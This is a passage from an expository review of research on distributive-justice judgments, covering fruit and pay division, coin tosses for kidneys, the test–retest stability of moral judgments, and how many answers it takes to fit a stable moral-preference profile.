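Fixed weights can account for this decline. In the original problem, equal benefit produces 200 milligrams less vitamin than the division with the highest total. The loss is 640 milligrams when Smith gets 20 milligrams per fruit, and 909 when he gets 9.1. A person might care more about equal benefit than about the first two losses but not the third. No weights on these quantities could account for the difference between needs and tastes, because the quantities are the same in both cases. The model would need another feature for why Smith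 benefits less.

In real life, it is often hard to tell whether a difference between people is one of need, taste or productivity. Yaari and Bar-Hillel borrow the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's example of a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials, which might be said to fit any of the three. Their follow-up, *Judgments of Distributive Justice* (1992), found that when the difference was one of need, people gave the less efficient user a larger share, but when it was one of taste, they gave more to the person who got more pleasure from the good. It concludes that just divisions are hard to predict outside the laboratory because real problems aren't labelled as matters of need or taste.

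Even people who say they care about equality might disagree about what "half each" means. In another problem, a man has to split an estate worth $1,000 between two brothers. Reuben is convinced it is worth $1,200, and Simeon is convinced it is worth $800. Of 62 respondents, 52% gave each brother $500. The other 48% gave Reuben $600 and Simeon $400, so that each would believe he had received half.

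Most people in the study were applicants to the Hebrew University who had five minutes to answer the question at the end of their entrance exam. They may have treated it as a puzzle with a correct solution. Yaari and Bar-Hillel considered this possibility, but audiences at relaxed lectures gave similar answers.

### Apples, pills and the wording of the options

Hurley, Buckley and colleagues (2009), in *Preferences over the Fair Division of Goods*, tested whether people's views of a fair division depend on the good being divided. They asked students and members of the public to divide either apples or pills, both of which improved the recipients' health. The divisions on offer followed five principles: equal amounts, equal benefit, the largest total benefit, relative need, and helping the worst off. Respondents gave benefit only somewhat more weight when dividing pills than when dividing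 apples.

How the options were described mattered more. Respondents saw the quantities, a statement of the principle behind each division, or both. Support for equal benefit was in line with earlier research when people saw only quantities, but support for the principles shifted noticeably when they saw only the statements. Those who saw both answered more like those who saw only quantities. Hurley and colleagues suspect that many participants did not understand which quantities followed from which principle.

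If this is right, a quiz that offers "two thirds for Ben" and one that offers "more for the person in need" could produce different profiles of the same person. Her answers to the numerical version show which outcomes she accepts, but in the verbal version she may choose the principle that sounds best to her. A researcher could measure how often the answers conflict by giving each person both versions.

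### Dividing pay at work

Questions about dividing cake or fruit involve small stakes and people whose jobs and histories aren't described. In *From principles to practice*, Gilgen and Zangger (2025) asked respondents in a representative Swiss survey to divide 18,000 francs a month, as they thought fair, among a cleaner, a nurse and a doctor who were all new full-time employees of a hospital. The employees' commitment, family situation, health, gender and ethnic background varied. An equal split would have given each employee 6,000 francs.

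On average, respondents gave the nurse about 800 francs more than the cleaner, and the doctor about 3,150 more. A very committed employee got about 825 francs more than one with little commitment. As for need, having two children added about 300 francs, and poor health made no difference. In this setting, merit counted for much more than need.

The large premium for doctors is hard to interpret because it could reflect a reward for skill and long training or respect for a high-status profession. Respondents may also have started from what doctors earn, since people often treat customary pay as a guide to fair pay. Those who thought existing pay gaps were much too wide gave the doctor less and the cleaner more. A profile based on this question alone could therefore record a heavy weight on merit for someone who was only following customary pay.

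Respondents also gave women about 225 francs less than men, and gave men with Serbo-Croatian or Arabic names 170 to 180 francs less than men with Swiss names. Few respondents would call this a moral principle, but it can distort a profile. If Ana always does the baking in a quiz and Ben is always hungry, someone who tends to give women less would appear to care little about effort and a lot about need. The designer can prevent this by swapping the names in half of the questions. Gilgen and Zangger avoided the problem by varying gender and names independently of the other characteristics.

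Each respondent divided the money only once, so these figures are averages for the Swiss public.

### Sharing a windfall, and keeping some of it

A question about sharing a lottery win differs from the fruit problems because the friends bought the ticket, whereas nobody had a prior claim to the grapefruit. A respondent who gives Ana the larger share of the £900 may want to reward her for paying more. The respondent may also think that Ana owns the winnings in proportion to her stake, or that the two friends must have agreed to split them that way when they bought the ticket. Yaari and Bar-Hillel list contribution and legitimate claims as separate grounds for unequal shares, and they kept both out of their problems.

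These grounds differ from effort. Baking a cake takes work, while winning a lottery takes money for a ticket and luck. Someone who thinks hard work deserves a reward may see no reason to reward a lucky purchase. Labelling both features "effort" would combine two opinions when she may hold only one of them.

The size of the prize may also matter. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation*, a survey of the Chinese public, found that people preferred to spread small health gains over many patients but to concentrate large ones on fewer. The fitted curve changed direction at a gain of about 4.6 years. People may not treat money this way, but the result is a reason not to assume that a person would divide £900 and £9 million by the same rule.

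So far, the respondent has been an *impartial spectator*, someone who divides a good between other people and neither gains nor loses by it. Many lottery questions instead ask how she would share her own winnings. Her answer then also depends on how much she wants the money. Suppose she paid three quarters of the price of a ticket and keeps three quarters of the prize. She may believe that shares should match contributions, or she may want more for herself.

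Reversing the roles helps to separate these explanations. If her friend paid three quarters and she gives the friend three quarters, she is following the contribution rule even though it leaves her with less. If she still keeps three quarters for herself, she is probably being selfish. She might instead propose half each, on the grounds that friends should share equally. That answer and her original one would each seem principled alone, but together they suggest that she picks whichever principle gives her more. A model with no feature for her own share would probably give her moderate weights on both equality and contribution.

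Occupation may make a difference here too. In Ahlert, Felder and Vogt's *Which patients do I treat?*, prospective economists and physicians allocated treatment among recipients who differed in their minimum needs and in how much they would benefit. The choice also affected the allocator's own payoff. The economists tended to maximize their own earnings, while the physicians' choices came closer to treating as many people as possible or to helping the worst off. If researchers compared only how the two groups treated patients, they could mistake a difference in self-interest for a disagreement about fairness.

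A profile meant to predict generosity still needs questions about the respondent's own money. But they should come with questions in which she is a spectator, so that the model can estimate the weight she puts on her own gain separately from her views about fairness. Even this weight may be too low, because she gives up no real money when she answers a hypothetical question generously.

### Drawing lots

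A "lottery question" asks whether to choose by chance who receives something that cannot be divided, such as a kidney, a single concert ticket or the last place on a course.

The economist Peter Diamond described the basic puzzle in a 1967 comment on John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Suppose Ana and Ben would benefit equally from a kidney and nobody else is affected. Giving it to Ana gives her a benefit of 1 and Ben 0. Tossing a coin gives each of them an expected benefit of one half. The expected total is 1 either way, so a utilitarian like Harsanyi has no reason to prefer the coin. Diamond preferred it because it gives Ben a fair chance.

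His preference conflicts with a standard axiom of decision theory. If giving the kidney to Ana is exactly as good as giving it to Ben, the axiom implies that a random choice between them is only as good as either one. A defender of the axiom can point out that one person gets the kidney and the other does not, with or without the toss. Diamond answers that fairness depends on how the decision is made as well as on its outcome.

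The philosopher John Broome explained why a fair chance might matter in *Fairness* (1990). On his account, a person has a *claim* to a good when someone owes it to them in particular, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When two people have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either leaves the other's claim entirely unmet. A lottery gives each a partial substitute, an equal chance of getting the kidney. If Ana's claim were twice as strong as Ben's, the same reasoning would support giving her a two-in-three chance.

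The drawback is that one time in three the kidney would go to the person with the weaker claim. Broome accepts that other considerations can outweigh fairness. If one patient would live far longer with the kidney, it may be right to give it to her directly, even though this treats the other somewhat unfairly. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he also offers a way to reconcile Diamond's preference with the axiom. He argues that losing a fair draw and losing without a chance are different outcomes for Ben, and that a full description of the options should include the difference.

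The same addition is necessary in a moral profile. Suppose a model scores a coin toss as the average of its two possible results. That average always lies between the scores for giving the kidney to Ana and giving it to Ben, so the model can never make the coin toss the single most likely choice. At best, all three options tie. To describe a respondent who always wants to toss a coin, the researcher has to add a feature for giving people an equal chance.

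A respondent who refuses to toss a coin is harder to interpret. In *Decisions by coin toss*, Gideon Keren and Karl Halvor Teigen (2010) ran several experiments with dilemmas in which people agreed that no argument clearly favoured one option, but still strongly opposed tossing a coin to decide. Participants found a coin toss especially inappropriate in matters of life and death, even when they agreed that the people involved should have the same chance of being saved. They disliked using an actual coin more than the general idea of a random choice, but were more willing to accept a coin toss where the decision-maker might otherwise play favourites.

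Keren and Teigen suggest that a coin toss conflicts with the idea that a responsible person bases decisions on reasons. So a respondent who rejects the coin and picks Ana doesn't necessarily think Ana has the stronger claim. She may believe that both patients deserve an equal chance but feel that tossing a coin is a frivolous way to give them one. A survey could check this by asking separately whether the patients should have equal chances and which procedure the hospital should use.

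People who dislike lotteries may prefer to give everyone something when the good can be divided. In *Allocating health care resources*, a questionnaire study about dividing medical treatment, many respondents wanted to avoid excluding any patient completely. This compromise is impossible with a single kidney. Someone who always gave every patient some treatment might then toss a coin, save the sicker patient or save the one who would benefit most, and we could not tell which from her earlier answers.

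### From one kind of dilemma to another

A profile learned from cake-sharing questions is more useful if it also predicts how the person would allocate a kidney or judge a lie. It can do this only if the person gives the same considerations roughly the same importance in different settings.

Research on utilitarian attitudes gives one reason for doubt. Psychologists long measured these attitudes with dilemmas that ask whether to sacrifice one person to save several. But a utilitarian also thinks that a distant stranger's welfare matters as much as a friend's. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, developed a questionnaire that measures the two attitudes separately. In the general public, they were largely independent, so people who accepted harm for the greater good were not noticeably more concerned for strangers.

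People with more empathy tended to score higher on impartial concern and lower on accepting harm, and accepting harm was associated with mild psychopathic traits. Among moral philosophers, however, the two attitudes were closely associated, perhaps because philosophers try to make their opinions follow from a theory. For most other people, willingness to sacrifice one person to save five does not reliably predict whether they would give a stranger an equal share, so a profile needs a separate weight for each attitude.

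Results from economic games are more encouraging. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014), in *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable*, collected thousands of decisions from more than 1,400 people. Participants who paid to benefit others in one game tended to do so in other games too. Their decisions also correlated with their self-reported cooperation and with how much they helped in a task that required real effort.

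But cooperation did not correlate with punishing people who break social norms. The consistency was in people's willingness to give something up for someone else's benefit. An impartial spectator gives up nothing, so her answers about other people's cake cannot show how willing she is to make such a sacrifice. Likewise, two people who are generous with their own money may disagree completely about whether Ana's work or Ben's hunger should decide who gets more.

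Similar situations can also produce different judgments. For *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short scenarios, 50 for each of six kinds of action, including stealing, euthanasia and lying for one's own benefit. The 101 participants said whether they blamed, supported or felt neutral about what the character did. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. About 59% supported the farmer and 18% blamed him, but responses to other killings were very different.

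Morlat and colleagues sorted the variants of each action into groups that had received similar judgments. They then had language models identify the features that the scenarios in each group shared, and used them to predict judgments. The method matched the majority's verdict in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% for language models that judged the scenarios directly. The features are not always reliable. For example, the farmer scenario got the label "armed attacker", although its text mentions no weapon except the farmer's.

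This study predicted what most people would say, so it cannot show whether knowing a person's judgments about stealing would help predict their judgments about euthanasia. People might change their verdicts from scenario to scenario and still differ from one another in stable ways. For example, one person might always be a little more forgiving than another.

In the fruit problems, replacing apples with pills changed people's divisions only modestly, while replacing a need with a taste changed them a great deal. A profile may therefore transfer more easily from cake to bread than from a Ben who is hungry to one who just loves cake, though this is a guess based on averages. To test it, a researcher could fit a respondent's weights to her answers about cake, then check whether those weights predict her answers about bread, tastes and kidneys better than the most common answer among other respondents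 does.

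## How often does a person answer the same dilemma differently?

If a respondent chooses one patient to receive a kidney on Monday and the other on Thursday, no fixed set of weights can confidently predict both answers. Researchers have measured how often this happens by giving people the same kidney comparisons up to twenty times. People hardly ever change their answer when nearly everyone agrees about a comparison, but when a comparison divides people, a person asked twice gives different answers about a fifth of the time.

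### Ten sessions in two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay. Each session had 60 questions about which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants could complete up to ten sessions, on five days a week for two weeks. Most of the pairs were random, and two were attention checks, in which one patient would lose years of life from the transplant. Six other pairs were repeated in every session.

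The researchers designed three of these six comparisons to be easy and three to divide people. Each comparison appeared once per session in the first study and twice per session in the second, so a participant who finished all ten sessions of the second study answered it twenty times. The researchers swapped the patients' sides at random and shuffled the list of features to make participants less likely to recognise a pair. The swapping also exposes bored respondents, because someone who always clicked the same side would pick each patient about half the time.

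Patients in the second study differed in the years of life they would gain, number of elderly dependants, years on the waiting list, hours they could work afterwards and weight. In one easy comparison, the first patient was overweight, would gain 20 years, had one dependant and could work 30 hours a week. The second was morbidly obese, would gain 10 years, had no dependants and could not work. Participants chose the first patient in 99.7% of their answers.

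In one contested comparison, the first patient would gain 10 years, had one dependant, had waited five years, could work 20 hours and was underweight. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependants, had waited three years, could work 40 hours and was obese. The answers split 53% to 47%.

Boerstler and colleagues measured consistency as *response stability*, the percentage of times a person gave their own more frequent answer to a repeated comparison. Someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%. The table shows the averages. Its last two columns are calculated from the published figures, as the next part explains.

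| Comparison | Share of answers for the more popular patient | Average response stability | Two answers from one person differ | Answers from two people differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second study, three easy pairs | over 99% | 99.0–99.6% | 1–2% | 1–2% |
| Second study, contested pair 1 | 63% | 85.8% | 20% | 47% |
| Second study, contested pair 2 | 53% | 86.4% | 19% | 50% |
| Second study, contested pair 3 | 72% | 87.9% | 17% | 40% |
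| First study, contested pair | 59% | 89.7% | 14% | 48% |

The table includes only one contested pair from the first study because the other two did not divide people as intended. In each of those two, about 92% of answers favoured the same patient, and average stability was 95.3% for one pair and 93.9% for the other.

Boerstler and colleagues say in their abstract that participants changed their responses to controversial scenarios 10–18% of the time, but their discussion gives a range of 10–15%. Their tables support the lower range. Subtracting average stability from 100% gives 10.3% for the controversial pair in the first study and 12.1% to 14.2% for those in the second.

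These averages conceal large differences between people. Only 5 of the 52 participants analysed in the second study gave the same answer every time to all six repeated comparisons. On any one contested pair, between 15 and 23 people never changed their answer, while three or four were close to an even split. (These counts are approximate, because the published rows add up to 55 people.)

Few of the changed answers seem to have been misclicks. After each choice in the second study, a window showed participants which patient was about to get the kidney and let them go back. They did so in fewer than 2% of cases, even on the contested pairs.

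### What a stability of 86% means

Response stability cannot fall below 50%, because it is the share of times the person gave their more frequent answer. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would average about 62% over ten askings, since ten tosses seldom produce exactly five heads. An average of 86% is therefore about two thirds of the way from coin-tossing to perfect consistency. The coin-tosser would average 59% over twenty askings and 75% over two, so stability figures from studies with different numbers of repetitions are not directly comparable.

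A more intuitive number is the chance that two answers from the same person differ. If someone picks patient A 80% of the time, the chance that she picks A and then B is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. The chance that she picks B and then A is also 16%, so her two answers differ 32% of the time. For a person with stability s, the chance is 2s(1 − s).

If every participant had a stability of exactly 86.4%, the average for contested pair 2, this formula would give 23.5%. But suppose that half of them never changed their answer and the other half had a stability of 72.8%. The average would still be 86.4%, yet the first half would never disagree with themselves and the second half would do so 39.6% of the time, which makes 19.8% overall. So the calculation needs the spread as well as the average:

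Chance of two different answers = 2 × (m − m² − v)

Here m is the average stability and v is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. For contested pair 2, the standard deviation is 0.144, so the chance is 2 × (0.864 − 0.746 − 0.021), or about 19%. This is slightly too low because it includes cases where the same asking is drawn twice. Correcting for that adds about one percentage point, bringing the chance to about 20%.

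Changing one's answer a fifth of the time is a lot for a question about who gets a kidney. But two different people disagree on the same question half the time, so a person's own earlier answer predicts her next one much better than a stranger's answer does. This would not be true if people were choosing at random.

On the easy pairs, a person who answers the same question twice gives different answers 1–2% of the time, and two people also disagree 1–2% of the time. The answers are therefore very consistent but don't show how one person differs from another. If a quiz designer removed every question that people answer inconsistently, the quiz would look more reliable but would lose many of the questions that distinguish people.

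### A larger study with more trade-offs

The main weakness of these two studies is their small size, with 19 people analysed in the first and 52 in the second. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the design with more people and eight patient features: child dependants, years of life gained, drinking, violent crimes, obesity, working hours, time on the waiting list and the chance that the body rejects the kidney. They analysed 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions. Sessions had 60 comparisons, took about 22 minutes and were about two days apart. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, so each person answered each of them six to ten times, before the researchers removed a few very slow answers.

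The repeated comparisons differed in how evenly they divided the advantages between the two patients. In two, one patient was better on a single feature and the other on the remaining seven. For example, one patient would gain 15 years of life rather than 10, but had no children, had waited one year rather than seven, had two violent convictions and was worse on every other feature. In another two, two features favoured each patient and the other four were equal. In the last two, Keswani and colleagues aimed to have four features favour each patient.

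On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Their answers were most stable in the two lopsided comparisons.

An instability of 20% is high on this measure, since someone who answered by tossing a coin would average only 34% to 38% over six to ten askings. The chance that two answers differ depends on how the instability is spread, but for an average of 20% it must lie between a little over a fifth and a little over a third. The answers were therefore somewhat less stable than those on the contested pairs in the earlier studies. The additional features may have made the choices harder. The participants may also have been less careful than those of Boerstler and colleagues, who admitted only people with an approval rating of at least 98% for their previous work on Prolific.

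### Sacrificing one to save five

People are inconsistent about other dilemmas too. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, nearly all British, the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each, somebody could save several people by causing one person's death. In one, a surgeon could kill a patient and use his organs to save five others. In another, a visitor to a chemical plant could divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. Participants rated whether the person should do it on a seven-point scale, with "Neither" in the middle. The researchers changed the characters' names the second time to make the dilemmas harder to recognise.

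On average, 14% of participants reversed their answer, moving from one side of the scale to the other. The rate ranged from 8% for the surgeon dilemma to 20% for the gas dilemma. The average reversal covered 3.6 points on the scale, so most were more than tiny shifts around the middle.

Reversals are differences between two answers, so their rate should be compared with the 17–20% for the contested kidney pairs in the second study, not the 12–14% by which stability fell short of 100%. The kidney rate looks a little higher, but the kidney surveys had no "Neither" option. Another 11% of the answers to the sacrificial dilemmas moved onto or off the midpoint, and some of these would probably have been reversals if participants had been forced to choose a side both times.

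Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that psychologists sometimes use a single dilemma like these to decide whether someone is a utilitarian. At a reversal rate of 14%, about one person in seven would get a different label a week later.

The reversals were spread across more than half of the participants. Over the six dilemmas, 46% of participants never reversed, 33% reversed once, 16% twice and about 5% more often. If every participant had the same 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma, we would expect about 40% never to reverse, 40% to reverse once, 16% twice and 4% more often. The actual figures are close to these but slightly more spread out, so some people are probably less consistent than others.

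### Questionnaires and correlations

Research on moral questionnaires usually reports a *test–retest correlation*, which measures how closely people's scores on one occasion track their scores on the next, rather than how often people change their answers. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores line up perfectly and 0 if the first set doesn't help predict the second.

The correlation between people's first and second answers depends on how much people differ from one another as well as on how much each person changes, so a correlation of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of people gave the same answer. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question twice and 10 of them switch. If 50 people say yes each time, with five switching in each direction, the correlation is 0.8. If only five people say yes the first time and a different five say yes the second time, 10 people have again switched,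 but the correlation is about zero.

Real data from six sacrificial dilemmas show that a low reversal rate can occur with a relatively low correlation between first and later answers. The surgeon dilemma had the lowest reversal rate, 8%, but its correlation was only 0.61. In another dilemma, a mother can suffocate her crying baby to stop soldiers from finding a group in hiding. More participants reversed their answers to that one, 12%, but it had the highest correlation, 0.74. Most people probably agreed that the surgeon should not kill his patient, which left little variation for the first answers to predict.

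*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), a master's project at Duke University, compared the dilemmas with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire. The latter has seven scales, including family, reciprocity, fairness and property. Graham and colleagues had retested people on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire after 37 days, and Curry and colleagues had retested people on both questionnaires after a month. Hatemi and colleagues had given the Moral Foundations Questionnaire three times, with gaps of two and a half years and one year.

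| Material | Gap | Test–retest correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrificial dilemmas (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong) | 6–8 days | 0.55–0.74 |
| Moral Foundations (Graham and colleagues) | 37 days | 0.68–0.82 |
| Moral Foundations (Curry and colleagues) | 1 month | 0.46–0.75 |
| Moral Foundations (Hatemi and colleagues) | 2.5 years | 0.68–0.73 |
| Moral Foundations (Hatemi and colleagues) | 1 year | 0.73–0.83 |
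| Morality-as-Cooperation (Curry and colleagues) | 1 month | 0.66–0.87 |

The ranges overlap so much that sacrificial dilemmas do not stand out as less stable than the questionnaires. Rehren had expected them to be less stable because they are designed to be difficult. Psychologists often treat a correlation of 0.70 as acceptable, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that this is only a convention.

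Fairness had the lowest correlation of any scale in four of the five questionnaire rows. The gap was often only a few hundredths, and the questionnaires use general statements about right and wrong rather than questions about dividing a cake. Still, these figures are no evidence that people's views on fairness are unusually steady.

It also matters whether a correlation describes one answer or an average of several. In an earlier study, Helzer and colleagues averaged each person's yes-or-no answers to five sacrificial dilemmas and found a correlation of 0.66 between two occasions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found the same number and treat it as a replication, but they averaged the correlations for single dilemmas. An average should be more stable than any one answer, because some of the random changes cancel out. For the same reason, a profile fitted to many answers may be steadier than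 the answers themselves, although profiles fitted to single sessions of the kidney studies also differed from day to day.

Rehren also calculated how often people switched sides on the agree-or-disagree statements in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, such as one about whether it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money. The average reversal rate for each foundation was between 13% and 20% over two and a half years, and between 10% and 15% over the following year. In the sacrificial dilemmas, 14% of answers reversed over the first week, and 12% over a second week among the 241 people who took part a third time. If the two kinds of question are comparable, most of the inconsistency found after years is already present after a week.

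### When answers change

In the kidney studies, the clearest predictor of instability is a *close call*, a comparison in which the person's own weights give the two patients nearly the same score. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts this. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each participant's answers and calculated the difference between the patients' scores. On the contested pairs in the second study, people with a larger difference gave more stable answers (correlation 0.43). Keswani and colleagues found the same association across their six repeated comparisons.

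Part of this association could be an artefact. Boerstler and colleagues fitted the weights to all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated pairs. If someone keeps switching between two patients, the fitting procedure will tend to give these patients similar scores, so the switching itself makes the comparison look closer. Keswani and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting the weights only to comparisons that were not repeated. However, they do not describe rescaling the weights, which Boerstler and colleagues did. Without rescaling, a person who answers erratically gets small weights on everything, which makes every comparison look close. The association is probably real, since both studies found it and each avoided the other's problem.

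The number of differences between the patients matters much less. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, one of the easy pairs differed on all five features, as the three contested pairs did, but its stability was 99.0%. In Keswani and colleagues' study, the lopsided pairs differed on all eight features, but people answered them more consistently than the pairs that differed on only four. People seem to answer consistently despite many differences as long as most of them favor the same patient.

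Answers that take longer tend to be slightly less stable. On the three contested pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' second study, participants took 9 to 10 seconds on average when they gave their usual answer and 11 to 14 seconds when they gave the other one. People who took longer over a contested pair were also slightly less stable on it (correlation −0.16). Keswani and colleagues found a modest association in the same direction. A hard choice probably both slows people down and makes them more likely to change their answer, so these results don't show that thinking longer makes people inconsistent.

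Removing fast answers did not raise stability in Boerstler and colleagues' second study, which suggests that haste was not the main cause of changed answers. Average stability on the repeated pairs was 93.1% for all answers and 92.1% for those that took at least nine seconds. Haste may still matter for some people. Keswani and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by how much their answers and their fitted models changed. Participants whose answers and models were both unstable answered faster than those whose answers changed while their models stayed similar.

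Keswani and colleagues also found that people who spread their weights over more features were less stable. They estimate that someone who relied equally on four features would be about eight percentage points less stable than someone who relied equally on two. Four considerations may be harder to balance than two. However, erratic answers can make a person appear to give a small weight to features they ignore, so it is not clear which causes which.

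Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested whether personality and thinking style predicted who would reverse their judgments. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to do so. Scores for enjoying mental effort and for resisting a tempting wrong answer had weak effects in opposite directions. An earlier reversal was a much better predictor. Participants who had reversed between the first and second week had about five times the odds of reversing between the second and third as those who had not.

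Nearly half of the participants said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them with someone between sessions, but only 16% said this had changed their mind about any of them. This group accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. Some of the other participants may have been tired, distracted or in a different mood, but the study did not measure this.

### Who took part, and for how long

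Most people who began the kidney studies did not finish them. In Boerstler and colleagues' first study, 17 of 30 people answered all 600 questions, and the researchers analysed the 19 who answered at least half. In the second study, 29 of 82 people answered everything, and the researchers analysed 52. Keswani and colleagues started with 1,410 people. Of the 1,227 who passed attention checks, only 132 completed all five sessions.

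People who return for repeated sessions are probably more conscientious than those who drop out, so the published figures may underestimate how inconsistent a typical quiz-taker would be. But answering 600 questions about kidneys could have bored the participants and made them less consistent than they would be in a short quiz.

The participants had nothing at stake in their choices, and the studies did not specifically recruit doctors or kidney patients. A transplant surgeon who regularly makes such decisions might have firmer views or see more reasons on both sides.

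The kidney studies lasted between one and two weeks, so they cannot show how a person's answers change after a decade, a serious illness or the birth of a child. They could have shown whether even a few days make a difference, because participants in Boerstler and colleagues' second study and in Keswani and colleagues' study saw each repeated pair twice within the same session. But neither paper reports separately how often people contradicted themselves within that half hour. If they did so as often as they did between sessions, the days between sessions would have had little effect on their answers.

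## How many answers does it take for the profile to settle?

The number of answers needed depends on what "settle" means. It can mean that further answers no longer change the profile's weights, that they no longer change its predictions, or that the profile still predicts the person's answers on a later day. Predictions tend to settle before weights do. No number of answers from one sitting can show whether the profile will still predict the person's answers a week later.

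### How precisely answers fix a weight

A weight fitted to a limited number of answers is an estimate. Its *standard error* is roughly how far such an estimate tends to fall from the person's true weight. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the information that one answer provides about a weight is

p(1 − p) × (difference between the options on that feature)²

where p is the probability that the person chooses a given option. The standard error is one divided by the square root of the total information from all the answers.

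Suppose every question is a close call, so that p is 0.5, and every feature is a yes-or-no property that one option has and the other lacks. Suppose too that the questions are balanced, so that the option that rewards the baker is the more equal one in half of them and the less equal one in the rest. Each answer then provides 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.25, and after n answers

standard error = 1 / √(n/4) = 2 / √n

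In the cake example, one imaginary person had a weight of 0.5 on effort and another had a weight of 1.5. The table shows how precisely we could estimate the weight of 0.5 from different numbers of answers.

| Answers | Standard error | Where the estimate would fall 19 times in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0 to 1.0 |
| 256 | 0.125 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

After 16 answers, the estimate could be anywhere between a mild dislike of rewarding effort and the other person's weight of 1.5. Halving the error takes four times as many answers.

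These numbers are a best case. If a survey describes both options at random, a yes-or-no feature will be the same in both half the time. Answers to those questions provide no information about the feature's weight, so 64 useful answers take about 128 questions. Easy questions raise the number further because their answers provide less information. When a person would give the same answer 95% of the time, p(1 − p) is 0.0475, about a fifth of its value for a close call. At 99%, the level of the easy kidney pairs, it is about a twenty-fifth.

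The most informative questions are therefore the ones that people answer least consistently. Boerstler and colleagues consider this a serious challenge, because a model needs answers to hard questions to locate the point where a person switches options. But the formula already accounts for inconsistent answers to close calls, and even then one close call gives about as much information as five of the 95% questions. Inconsistency does more damage when the formula doesn't account for it, for example when someone also answers easy questions carelessly or when her weights change halfway through.

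Some close calls are also uninformative. If Ana did 51% of the baking and Ben did 49%, the choice of which one to reward may be close only because they differ so little. In a useful close call, each option has a large advantage over the other.

### Why predictions settle sooner

Ranking two considerations can take far more answers than predicting choices. The first person in the cake example had weights of 1.0 on equality, 0.8 on need and 0.5 on effort. If the estimates are independent, the standard error of the gap between two weights is √2 times the standard error of each. In the ideal survey, the gap between equality and effort would be twice its standard error after about 130 answers. The smaller gap between equality and need would take about 800.

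Suppose a shorter survey swaps the top two weights, giving need 1.0 and equality 0.8. In every question where all three features differ, the option favoured by two of them still scores higher, so the predicted choice is the same. The predicted choice changes only when equality conflicts with need and the options are equal on effort. Even then, each profile gives its favoured option a probability of just 0.55. A quiz could therefore predict this person's choices almost as well as possible and still wrongly rank need as what matters most to her.

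How soon a profile settles depends on what it is used for. An app that breaks ties between charities for someone needs stable predictions, while a quiz that announces "you value need above equality" needs stable weights. If someone weighs the two values almost equally, the quiz would have to ask more questions than most people are willing to answer.

### Inconsistent answers limit accuracy

More answers can't raise accuracy indefinitely. In one of the contested kidney pairs, participants gave their own more frequent answer 86% of the time on average. A fixed profile makes the same prediction each time the pair comes up, so even if it predicts each person's more frequent answer, it will be right only 86% of the time on average. To do better, a model would have to predict the days on which a person will depart from her usual choice.

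The same limit is about 99% on the easy pairs and averages 93% across the three easy and three contested pairs in the second study. A profile that got 90% right would therefore have little room to improve on this mixture, but would be doing badly on the easy pairs alone.

The limit also differs between people. In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a random forest to each participant's answers. The models' accuracy averaged 89% but ranged from 72% to 96%. The participant at 72% may have wavered a lot or followed a rule that the model missed. More answers would help uncover a missed rule but would not reduce wavering. Researchers need to repeat some questions to tell the two apart.

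### Profiles from separate sessions

The kidney studies provide the most direct evidence on how much a profile changes. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session of about 60 answers and used each model to predict the choice in every possible comparison, 5.76 million of them in the second study. They then counted how often two models of the same person predicted the same choice, which is what *profile stability* means here.

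For comparison, the researchers fitted models to all of each participant's sessions and counted how often two different people's models agreed. As in the first study, they also simulated a respondent who always followed a strict order of priorities, this time with years on the waiting list first.

| Profiles compared (second study) | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Same participant, two single sessions | 79.6% | 82.7% |
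| Two participants, all sessions of each | 73.4% | 77.7% |
| Simulated respondent, two single sessions | 88.6% | 89.3% |

Random forests trained on two sessions with the same participant disagreed on about 20% of comparisons. The models of the simulated respondent disagreed on 11%, even though its rule never changed, because sixty answers were too few to recover the rule. If the same applies to real participants, more than half of the apparent instability comes from a shortage of data rather than from day-to-day shifts in their moral priorities.

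Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining nine points as evidence that participants changed how they made decisions between sessions. They may be right, but this comparison can't establish it, because the simulated respondent never made random errors. Real people do, mostly on close calls, so even someone whose weights stayed fixed would produce less consistent models than the simulation. A better baseline would be a simulated respondent who makes such errors as often as the participants did.

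On average, a participant's sessions agreed with each other only about six points more than two strangers' profiles did. This comparison puts the agreement within a person at a disadvantage, because each single-session profile came from about 60 answers and each stranger's profile came from 300 to 600. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that people barely have moral profiles of their own.

As a rough calculation, if two sessions from the same person agree 79.6% of the time and their errors are independent, each session gets about 11.5% of that person's long-run predictions wrong. Adding errors at that rate to both strangers' profiles would lower their agreement from 73.4% to about 64%, which would widen the gap between same-person and stranger agreement from six points to 16. The true gap is probably somewhere in between, because errors cluster on close calls, where two strangers' profiles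 may agree only by luck anyway. Comparing single sessions from different people would measure it directly, but the paper does not include that comparison.

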